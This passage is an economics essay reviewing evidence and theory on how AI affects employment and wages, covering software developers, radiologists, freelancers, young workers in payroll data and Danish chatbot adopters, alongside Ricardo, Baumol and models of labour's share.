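Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, look at software because AI's capabilities have advanced furthest in that profession. Software also has the most complete evidence. TPRI (2026), Bessen's research group at Boston University, argues that higher productivity has brought lower prices, better software and many new products, and that demand has grown enough to employ more developers.

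Figures on how much code AI writes measure only output. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Customers buy working software rather than code, and a model may write far more lines than a person would for the same function. Engineers also spend much of their time on work other than writing code. Demand for software therefore need not have risen 45-fold to keep the same number of engineers busy. The figures do not show whether Claude has led Anthropic to employ more engineers or fewer.

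Total developer employment has held up well. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, cites August 2026 data showing that developers' share of American employment was near its record high and rising steeply. He thinks new tasks explain part of this, since engineers now decide what code to ask AI for, check it and fit it into products. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, finds that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000.

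Employment of programmers has nevertheless grown more slowly since ChatGPT launched. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) identifies occupations that involve a lot of programming by combining a monthly household survey with an official database of job tasks. These occupations employ about 3.7 per cent of American workers, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Slower growth in the industries that employ coders may be one reason for the slowdown, since about a third of coders work for firms that provide IT services to other companies. But Crane and Soto still found a sharp slowdown after adjusting for conditions in each industry, so something seems to have affected coders in particular.

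The two sets of results are compatible. An occupation whose growth has halved can still gain share of total employment if the total is growing even more slowly, and Crane and Soto's group includes many people who are not called developers.

The slowdown in employment growth weakens the case for a Jevons effect. Employment growth slows when productivity growth rises by more than output growth. In Bessen's figures, output per developer grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster after 2022 than between 2003 and 2022, so output growth would have had to rise by the same amount to keep employment growing at its old rate. If AI caused the slowdown, customers have bought more software, but not enough to use all the labour that AI saved.

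AI probably did not cause all of the slowdown, which began around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI could do very little professional programming. The best AI system solved 4.4 per cent of the problems on one widely used coding test in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates had been rising since March 2022. Crane and Soto's adjustment removes these influences only if they affected coders and other workers in the same industry equally, but a software company that has hired too many programmers may stop hiring them before it stops hiring accountants.

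The averages also hide a difference between younger and older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that American listings for software jobs had risen by 15 per cent, mostly because of senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen by 20 per cent. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, describes a collapse in entry-level openings for computer science graduates in New York City. Generative AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill, so listings may overstate hiring, but that can't explain a shortage of listings for beginners.

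### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, Chicago Booth Review reports a persistent shortage of radiologists and backlogs of more than a month at some hospitals and imaging centres. The American College of Radiology calls the shortage a "crisis". The college also lists more than 500 AI imaging products that American regulators have cleared. These products find possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports.

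There is little sign that AI has lowered the price of reading scans, the first step in a Jevons effect, though people often cite radiology as an example of one. American insurers generally pay a set fee for reading a scan, and a hospital that reads scans faster does not usually charge less for them. Insured patients pay only part of the fee anyway, and their doctors decide whether they need a scan. Demand for radiologists has grown partly because the population is ageing, which would have happened without AI.

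Efficiency can also increase output without lowering prices when there is a backlog. Suppose a hospital's doctors order 1,000 scans a week and its radiologists can read only 900. If AI lets them read 10 per cent more, they read 990, the queue still grows, and the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. Capacity exceeds orders only when the gain passes 11 per cent. If AI doubled the radiologists' speed, they could read 1,800 scans a week. Once they had cleared the queue, the hospital would need little more than half of them, unless doctors ordered more scans because the results came back sooner. A shortage therefore delays automation's effect on employment, but it is not evidence of what that effect will be.

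A shortage also tends to raise pay, which makes each reading more expensive and works against a Jevons effect.

Rules and the content of the job limit how much labour AI can remove. Radiologists compare an abnormality with the patient's history, judge its urgency, discuss it with other doctors and sign the report, for which they are legally responsible. An AI product that detects tumours better than a radiologist still leaves these tasks to a person. Hinton's forecast failed because he generalised too quickly from one task to the whole job. Its failure does not show how strongly demand for scans responds to their cost. Comparing staff numbers at hospitals that adopted AI early with those at similar hospitals that adopted it late would test for a Jevons effect better than looking at the growth of the profession.

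### Translators and other freelancers

Demand for translation has fallen, at least for freelancers, contrary to what Brynjolfsson suggested. In a review of the evidence available up to September 2025, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online labour markets fell by 20 to 50 per cent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. Demand for work on AI itself rose.

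The likely reason is that clients can now often get a usable translation without a translator. People almost certainly translate far more text than they did five years ago, because machine translation costs almost nothing. Most of this growth creates no work for people, as with dialled telephone calls.

The fall in online demand probably overstates the loss across the profession. Clients use freelance websites mainly for short, clearly defined jobs, which are the easiest to automate. The figures leave out court interpreters, staff translators and much of the work done through agencies. Some of these translators may now be correcting machine output at a lower rate per word, which would affect their earnings before it affected how many of them are employed.

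*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on freelance work in general. The researchers work for OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and both companies would benefit from a finding that AI and freelancers complement each other. They sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job-posting categories, then compared how often people used ChatGPT for each kind of work with how often clients hired someone to do it.

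Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations but 1.3 per cent of the Upwork postings. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. Of the 63 categories, 43 fitted a pattern of substitution, in which work that people often did with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and other work gained share. Of the other 20, six gained share despite heavy use of ChatGPT, and 14 lost share despite light use.

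Web development, one of the exceptions, lost 2.0 percentage points of share in the year to the first half of 2026, the largest loss of any category, though it accounted for less than half a per cent of the conversations. People who build websites with AI may well use coding agents instead of a chatbot, which may explain why so few of the conversations were about web development. Translation was not among the fifteen categories that lost the most share that year, so most of its decline may have come earlier.

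Total postings on Upwork fell between 2023 and 2025, so a category's share could rise even as clients posted fewer jobs in it. Video and animation, for instance, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace, but the category would still have shrunk if total postings fell by more than a quarter.

Chin and colleagues also found that fixed-price projects related to AI had budgets about 52 per cent higher than other projects of the same type in the same month. But clients may end up paying more or less than the advertised budget, and larger projects do not necessarily mean more hours of work across the marketplace. A client who once hired three freelancers for three small jobs may now hire one for a bigger job. Chin and colleagues are cautious about substitution because they could not link individual ChatGPT users to clients on Upwork.

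### Young workers in American payroll data

The best-known study of AI and employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers all these kinds of office work and many others. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares changes in employment for workers of different ages.

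Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the most exposed groups was about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent.

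News reports have quoted three figures from this study that are not all comparable. The first version, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 per cent, and the November 2025 version reported 16 per cent, both from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. The third figure, 19 per cent, is a simple comparison without that adjustment. By the same comparison, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points in eleven months.

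The gap comes from firms hiring fewer newcomers. The rate at which young workers in exposed occupations lost or left their jobs fell by at least as much as it did for young people in less exposed work. Base pay has hardly changed in relation to exposure, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations where AI is most useful.

Changes in employment also varied with how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the payroll records with Anthropic's published data on whether Claude users hand over a task completely or work through it with the model. In occupations where users handed over more of their tasks, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use. The association weakened steadily with age. Where users more often worked with the model, employment of workers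 over 40 rose slightly, by about 2.4 per cent per standard deviation for those aged 41 to 49. This kind of use had no clear effect on employment of the youngest workers.

This finding gives some support to the distinction between automation and labour-augmenting technology, and it is the part of the study that is hardest to explain any other way. It does not test elasticity directly, because the payroll records contain no prices or sales. In terms of Autor and Thompson's work on expertise, AI may be taking over the tasks that beginners used to do while leaving those that need experience.

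Part of the 19 per cent gap could come from young people choosing or finding different work, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19 per cent of these jobs. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten move from exposed to unexposed work. Exposed occupations then employ 90 and unexposed ones 110, a shortfall of 18 per cent, though nobody is out of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 per cent, so gains in less exposed work have made up for much of the decline in exposed work. Employment of people aged 35 to 40, however, grew by 11 per cent.

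### Interest rates, remote work and education

AI-exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI: their workers tend to be better paid and better educated, and more of them can work from home. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that AI models could do very little in 2022 and lists rising interest rates, over-hiring in the pandemic and remote work as other possible causes of changes in employment. Remote work might harm beginners in particular, since they learn less on the job when their colleagues are elsewhere.

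Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Relative change (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
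| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to rates include construction, where AI does little. But that sensitivity is measured from rate changes before 2020, so it may not reflect how the 2022 rises affected technology companies. The gap is about as large excluding computer occupations, and only slightly smaller excluding technology firms, so a slump in technology hiring cannot fully explain it.

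Outsourcing abroad does not seem to be the main cause either. Jobs that can be done remotely are the easiest to move to another country, but employment also weakened for young workers in exposed occupations that require them to be on site, such as receptionist and bank teller.

Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent link between AI and hiring is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounted for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found a link between AI exposure and a falling share of young people among new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and possibly from how each team identified junior workers.

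Education is the most serious problem for the study. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, and adjusting for all the controls leaves an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so few occupations differ in exposure but not in education. Among occupations with few graduates, employment of young people still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, so a problem specific to graduates is unlikely to explain the whole result.

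Researchers also disagree about timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk of unemployment in these jobs began rising too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes similar work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that postings for exposed jobs began to fall in 2022 as interest rates rose.

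The payroll data show the same early decline, but most of the fall came after relative employment had returned to its pre-pandemic level. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020. It was back at its 2018–19 level by November 2022, which looks like the end of a pandemic boom. It then fell by about another 17 points over three and a half years, even though interest rates stopped rising and later came down. An unwinding boom explains the first fall much better than the second.

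The size of the national gap is uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the relative decline was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 95 per cent interval for the survey estimate runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both show a decline of more than 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference.

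Another possibility is that young people found jobs at firms outside the payroll sample, which includes few businesses with under ten employees. This would fit Slok's argument that recent graduates are starting and joining new companies. A shortfall at established firms would then overstate the harm to young workers, but not the loss of junior jobs at those firms.

### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

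Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations doesn't show whether an employer uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured AI use through a survey in Denmark, where Statistics Denmark can link survey answers to each person's official employment record. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists, teachers and customer support staff. They then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

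By December 2024, adopting chatbots had not measurably changed workers' earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. This held in all 11 occupations studied, including among workers who used chatbots every day. Low use does not explain the result, because where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained their staff, 93 per cent of workers had used one at work and 19 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day.

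The content of the work did change. Of the workers who saved time, 85 per cent spent it on other tasks in the same job. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other workers, but too few changed occupation to affect the average.

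Denmark has also seen a decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations. But firms that adopted chatbots cut their hiring of young people no more than other firms did, which is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that a firm buys AI and stops hiring juniors. An indirect effect remains possible. A firm may hire less because it expects to use AI later, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already uses it. But if firms with chatbots were taking customers from rivals, they should have grown faster than other firms, and they did not.

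For the same reason, these results provide no evidence of a Jevons effect at the firms that used AI, though they don't rule one out for whole industries. If chatbots save the average worker 3 per cent of their time, and labour is the only cost, an elasticity of 1.5 would raise employment by only about 1.5 per cent, and an elasticity of 0.5 would reduce it by as much. Both changes are within Humlum and Vestergaard's margin of error. But a single firm that had cut its prices by 3 per cent should have taken noticeable business from its rivals. Adopters did not expand, which suggests that few had passed on any savings after two years. The study could not check firms' sales because the registers had no financial data on them after 2022.

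Results from data that end in December 2024 are a poor guide to the effects of the agents of 2026, which can carry out whole projects. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 mostly answered questions and drafted text.

### Resilient employment and missing entry-level jobs

Since the release of ChatGPT, no large dataset has shown AI reducing total employment. In September 2026, Smith pointed out that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job was close to its highest level ever, even though tariffs and the war with Iran should have reduced it. If AI were destroying many jobs, something would have to be creating others, and he suggests that this may be AI itself. Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026) quotes The Economist's judgement that the first effects on employment "look positive".

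The evidence that AI has raised employment is weaker than the evidence against a large negative effect. The most frequently cited support is a December 2025 report by the investment firm Vanguard, quoted by Angelo. Vanguard found that jobs and real wages had grown faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labour market, and inferred that AI was mostly making workers more productive. But many exposed occupations are well-paid professions that have been growing for decades, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the earlier trend.

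Other sources disagree about the direction of the difference and show slower employment growth in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the ADP sample, total employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, but by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In Australia, DEWR, the federal employment department, found growth of 5.6 per cent in the most exposed fifth and 9.5 per cent in the least exposed between November 2022 and February 2026. It found no sign of broad upheaval, and young people's employment had mostly held up. These figures don't adjust for earlier trends either, but they show how much the result depends on the choice of occupations and period.

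Unemployment surveys can miss a fall in entry-level hiring, the problem that worries researchers most. Brookings describes a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less among people from occupations exposed to AI than among others. The survey they used classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate still looking for a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

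Workers' own reports have the same gap. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, conducted in July and August. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 per cent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI and 9 per cent said they had gained a promotion that they linked to it. The first figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point. However, workers may not know why an employer dismissed them, and they cannot report losing a job that a company decided not to advertise.

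Data on young people in general are mixed. Angelo reports that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2 per cent in September 2025 to 5.6 per cent the following March. But at the end of 2025, 42.5 per cent of recent graduates were in jobs that did not require a degree, the highest level since 2020, and their unemployment rate was about 1.5 percentage points above that of all adults. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* reports a September 2026 study that, contrary to the Stanford results, found no effect of AI on recent graduates.

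Optimists and pessimists can both be right about total employment because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. A 21-percentage-point gap in employment growth therefore equals at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample at that time. The Dallas Fed put the effect on national unemployment at about 0.1 percentage points in January 2026. An effect of this size would be hard to see in Smith's figures.

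Company announcements are weak evidence of how AI affects employment. Brookings warns that executives have an incentive to blame AI for layoffs, because that sounds better than admitting they hired too many people during the pandemic. Salesforce has said it will hire 1,000 more entry-level workers to build its AI systems, and IBM has said it will triple its entry-level hiring. Both companies sell AI to employers who worry about its effect on their staff, so these promises also call for caution.

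The two readings imply different outcomes for young workers. If firms are only slow to find new uses for beginners, as Smith's emphasis on new tasks would suggest, hiring should recover as firms learn what people can do alongside AI, and the gap in the payroll data should narrow. If AI has permanently taken over the tasks that beginners used to do, the gap should persist and spread to older age groups, because people who never got a first job at 23 will lack the experience for a more senior one at 28. So far, the estimated gap for workers aged 26 to 30 is about 5 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, while the gap for the youngest workers has widened steadily.

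## How spending, jobs and wages shift across the economy

When AI reduces the number of jobs in one sector, total employment need not fall, because the money saved can raise demand elsewhere. Competition may lower the price, so buyers have more to spend on other things. Firms that use the cheaper product may expand. A property developer who pays less for contracts, for example, can take on smaller deals. If the seller keeps the saving as profit, its owners can spend or invest it. How much work these savings create depends on where the money goes. Jevons made a similar point when he wrote that progress in one branch of industry excites activity in others, and the economy-wide rebound in energy use works through much the same channels.

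### Following a saving of 100

Suppose AI saves 125 in lawyers' wages on a batch of contracts and costs 25, so the price falls by 100. The clients already have all the contracts they want, and they spend the 100 elsewhere. The lawyers earned 50 an hour, so 2.5 hours of work disappear. A fifth of the 25 spent on AI becomes wages at the AI company, also at 50 an hour, which adds back 0.1 hours. The table compares three ways of spending the 100. The figures are all invented, and the wages include those that suppliers pay.

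| What clients buy | Share that becomes wages | Pay per hour | New hours of work | Net change in hours | Net change in total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 80% | 20 | 4.0 | +1.6 | −40 |
| Building work | 50% | 25 | 2.0 | −0.4 | −70 |
| Online games | 10% | 50 | 0.2 | −2.2 | −110 |

If the clients buy home care, the economy gains more hours of work than it lost. But total wages fall, and few of the lawyers are likely to become carers. If the clients buy online games instead, nearly all the work is lost.

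The money that is not paid as wages goes to the owners of companies, land and software, who spend it. Their spending only replaces what the lawyers used to spend, so it does not add a second round of jobs. If the owners save more than the lawyers did, and nobody borrows those savings to invest, total spending falls and jobs disappear in sectors unrelated to AI.

The example also keeps pay and total spending fixed. In practice, people looking for work may accept lower pay until firms hire them, and a central bank may cut interest rates to encourage spending. These adjustments can restore total employment after a few years, even if the money first goes to a sector that employs very few people, but they may do so by reducing wages.

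### Ricardo's chapter on machinery

Economists had argued for decades before Jevons about whether machinery creates enough demand for labour elsewhere to make up for the jobs it removes. According to the *compensation argument*, it does. The English economist David Ricardo believed this at first but later changed his mind. He explains his reasons for both views in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821.

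Ricardo illustrates his old view with stockings. If machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings and demand only doubles (a price elasticity of 0.5, in modern terms), half the workers lose their jobs. But the capital that employed them still exists, and its owner will want to use it, so the workers will soon be making something else. Ricardo thought buyers for the new goods could always be found because, as Adam Smith had observed, people can eat only so much but their desire for clothes and furniture has no limit.

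By 1821 he had realised that the capital might no longer be available to pay wages, because building the machine used it up. His example is a capitalist who both farms and manufactures:

1. He has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000.
2. One year he sets half the men to build a machine. They finish it, and it is worth £7,500. The other half produce goods worth £7,500.
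3. He is as rich as before and again takes £2,000 for himself. This leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages.
4. With the machine, the smaller workforce produces £7,500 a year, enough to replace the wages and pay the same profit.

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist loses nothing, but the money available for wages falls by 58 per cent. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". A firm that cut its payroll to pay for a data centre would be making much the same choice.

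Ricardo's example depends on unusual assumptions. It assumes that the employer pays wages from a stock of goods he has saved, so a year spent building a machine reduces what he can pay. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstructed the example with modern production theory and found that it holds only in particular circumstances, such as when the innovation concerns a product that is not needed, directly or indirectly, to make everything else.

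Ricardo heavily qualified his argument. He had assumed that a machine arrives suddenly, but he acknowledged that real inventions spread gradually and are mostly funded from new savings rather than from capital that already employs people. Cheaper goods also make it easier for owners to save, and he expected these savings to restore the demand for labour before long. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. The chapter gives good reasons to think that compensation can fail or come late, but only weak reasons to think that this is usual.

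He also noticed that spending supports more or fewer jobs depending on what people buy. A landlord who spends his income on servants employs many more people than one who spends the same amount on carriages and furniture, so workers have an interest in how the rich spend their money.

### Why workers move to sectors with slow productivity growth

Over the long run, spending has moved towards services that use a lot of labour. Baumol (1967) explained why in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, using a model with two sectors. Output per hour keeps growing in one sector, such as manufacturing, but hardly changes in the other, because the customer is buying the labour itself. For example, a half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of work, and audiences would object if it were performed with less. Schools can teach more pupils per teacher by enlarging classes, but they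 can't keep doing so indefinitely.

Workers can move between the sectors, so wages rise in both. In manufacturing, higher productivity offsets the higher wages. A concert takes as much labour as before, so its cost rises without limit relative to that of manufactured goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*.

If people go on buying goods and services in the same proportions, employment shifts to services as productivity in goods rises. Suppose 100 workers start out split evenly between the two sectors and productivity in goods rises fourfold. Keeping the proportions the same then takes 20 workers in goods and 80 in services, and output of both rises by 60 per cent. If productivity in goods rises sixteenfold, 94 people work in services and output is up by 88 per cent. Output can never quite double, however productive the factories become, because services would then need all 100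 workers, leaving nobody to make goods.

Demand for some services is elastic enough that people buy much less of them as prices rise. Baumol expected theatres and fine restaurants to struggle for this reason, and thought grand private houses had already become too expensive to run even for the wealthy. *Baumol's cost disease* need not be a disaster for health care and education, which people keep buying as prices rise. *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) finds strong support for the predicted rise in the relative price of services, and notes that a growing economy can spend an ever larger share of its income on services and still consume more goods.

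Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, extended the idea to any number of sectors. For two sectors *i* and *j* that make consumer products:

employment growth in *i* − employment growth in *j* = (1 − *ε*) × (productivity growth in *j* − productivity growth in *i*)

Here *ε* measures how readily buyers switch to a product that has become relatively cheaper. Suppose productivity grows by 1 per cent a year in sector *i* and 3 per cent in sector *j*. If *ε* is 0.5, employment grows 1 percentage point a year faster in sector *i* than in sector *j*. If *ε* is 1.5, it grows 1 percentage point a year faster in sector *j*. In this model *ε* is also the price elasticity of demand for each product, so the threshold of 1 that Bessen found for cloth applies to every sector.

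If *ε* stays below 1, the share of workers making consumer products eventually falls to zero in every sector except the one where productivity grows most slowly. Farming's long decline fits this pattern. But the model assumes that everyone has a job and that workers move freely between sectors, so it predicts where people will work but not what happens to them while they look for work.

### Estimates from 19 countries

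In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) examined whether jobs did reappear elsewhere, using data on 28 industries in 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. They measured productivity growth as the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital did not explain. Because a country's productivity figures are calculated partly from its employment figures, comparing the two could show a false link. To avoid this, they replaced each industry's productivity growth with the average for the same industry in the other countries. They then used data on what industries buy from one another to follow the effects along supply chains for five years.

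| Where employment changed | Effect of productivity growth on total employment (per cent a year) |
|---|---|
| In the industries that became more productive | −0.22 |
| In the industries that buy from them | +0.35 |
| In the industries that sell to them | +0.05 |
| Everywhere, because total income grew | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.48 |

Over 37 years, the losses in the first row add up to about 8 per cent of employment, but the total is a gain of nearly a fifth. The largest gain came from cheaper inputs. Telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport created especially many jobs elsewhere, because so many service industries buy from them.

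As Baumol predicted, work shifted towards industries with slower productivity growth. Hours worked in textiles and clothing fell by about 4 per cent a year while productivity grew by 2.1 per cent. In health and social work, hours grew by 2.9 per cent a year while measured productivity fell slightly. On average, an industry whose productivity grew 1 percentage point faster had employment growth about 0.95 percentage points slower. Under Ngai and Pissarides's formula, that slope would imply an *ε* of only about 0.05. Estimating *ε* from industries' shares of the value of output gives about 0.4. Both estimates are rough, because rising incomes also increased demand for health care and education and because productivity in those services is hard to measure, but both are well below 1.

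The gain from higher total income is the least reliable number in the table. Autor and Salomons estimated it from how employment in each industry moved with output in the rest of the economy, without the adjustments for year and business cycle that they made elsewhere. Jobs and output rise together in any boom, whatever caused it. Without this row, the table would still show a net gain of 0.18 per cent a year.

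It is less clear how far these results apply to AI. The productivity measure includes everything from better management to new machines, and Autor and Salomons warn that it cannot separate automation from other kinds of progress. Gains elsewhere would be smaller if AI took over tasks in the customer industries while also making their inputs cheaper.

### Two thresholds, for wages and for labour's share

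Higher employment does not necessarily bring higher pay. In industries that bought from more productive suppliers, Autor and Salomons found clear growth in employment but no clear growth in the total wage bill, although the wage bill estimate is imprecise.

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by *labour's share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, so wages can rise while labour's share falls if output per worker grows fast enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share in the United States fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Output per worker had to grow by 16 per cent to keep the average wage from falling. At 2 per cent a year, that takes less than eight years, so a decline of this size over 32 years slows the growth of the average wage but does not stop it.

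Productivity growth seems to be one cause of the decline. Autor and Salomons estimate that it reduced labour's share by about 0.27 per cent a year, or 6 percentage points over the whole period. Other industries made up for the lost jobs but not for this loss. But they found no such effect in the 1970s, and productivity cannot explain why labour's share fell faster in the 2000s, when productivity growth was slowing.

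Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works out when AI would lower wages and when it would lower only labour's share. Firms in the model use labour, physical capital such as buildings, and AI capital. The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is *σ*. Let *α* be physical capital's share of income, *s* be AI's share of what firms pay for labour and AI together, and *ρ* be 1 − 1/*σ*. If AI capital grows by 1 per cent while physical capital and hours of work stay fixed:

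change in wage = (1 − *α* − *ρ*) × *s* per cent

change in labour's share = −*ρ* × *s* per cent

The wage response equals the productivity effect, (1 − *α*) × *s*, minus the displacement effect, *ρ* × *s*. It changes sign when *σ* equals 1/*α*, which is about 3.03 if physical capital receives 33 per cent of income. The response of labour's share changes sign when *σ* equals 1.

| Elasticity of substitution between labour and AI | Wage | Labour's share |
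|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Rises | Rises |
| Between 1 and 3.03 | Rises | Falls |
| Above 3.03 | Falls | Falls |

Yango sets *σ* at 2, in the middle row. A 10 per cent increase in AI capital then raises output by 1.38 per cent and wages by 0.35 per cent, and lowers labour's share by about 1 per cent.

The threshold of 3.03 is much less precise than it looks, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between physical capital and the combination of labour and AI. With an elasticity of 0.8 the threshold falls to 2.42, and with 1.2 it rises to 3.64. Yango justifies the choice of *σ* by citing estimates of how readily firms substitute capital for labour, most of which lie between 0.4 and 0.7. If that range applied to physical capital in the model, the threshold would be between about 1.2 and 2.1, and wages would fall at a *σ* of 2 across most of that range.

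Investment has the opposite effect. AI makes buildings and equipment more productive, which gives investors a reason to add more. If they added enough to bring the return on physical capital back to its old level, the wage in this model would rise for any finite *σ*, because each worker would have more capital to work with. In Yango's full simulation, however, households save too little for this to happen quickly. Investment in AI at first draws money away from physical capital, and the wage response still turns negative at a *σ* of about 3. Wages could therefore fall for some years and recover later, but labour's share would not recover if *σ* stayed above 1.

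*Resolving the automation paradox* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about average pay. It argues that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker, and that the current American share is above that level. If so, more automation would raise the average wage. It adds that inequality might increase and that wages in some sectors might fall.

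### Workers, owners and buyers

In the same model, with *σ* at 2, workers start with 53 per cent of all income but receive only about 13 per cent of the increase in income. Owners of AI capital start with 14 per cent and receive about 53 per cent of the increase, and owners of physical capital receive the remaining third. Because there is more AI capital, each unit of it earns 4.65 per cent less than before, so early investors lose some of their advantage.

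These are shares of money income, and people also gain as buyers. When firms compete, most of a cost saving reaches buyers through lower prices, including buyers who lost their jobs. But each household gains only a little. If a product takes up 2 per cent of a household's budget and its price falls by half, the household saves 1 per cent of its budget, far less than a worker in that industry loses if their pay falls by a fifth. Households that spend most of their money on rent and care gain least if AI doesn't make those cheaper.

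Workers can also receive part of the gain as higher pay, depending on what the worker and the firm could each do without the other. Suppose a worker using AI produces 200 a day, the firm could produce 120 with the AI alone, and the worker could earn 50 elsewhere. Working together yields 30 more than these alternatives combined. If the worker and the firm split this equally, the wage is 50 plus 15, or 65. If the AI could produce nothing alone, they would split 150 and the wage would be 125.

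A union that won 80 per cent of the gain in the first case would raise the wage only from 65 to 74. Bargaining power is therefore worth most while the firm cannot do without the worker, as with a bottleneck task. Workers may do better to negotiate a share of future gains before AI can do the whole job. Baumol assumed that money wages would keep up with productivity in manufacturing, partly because organised labour would notice the gains and demand a share. That was easier to assume in 1967, when unions were much stronger.

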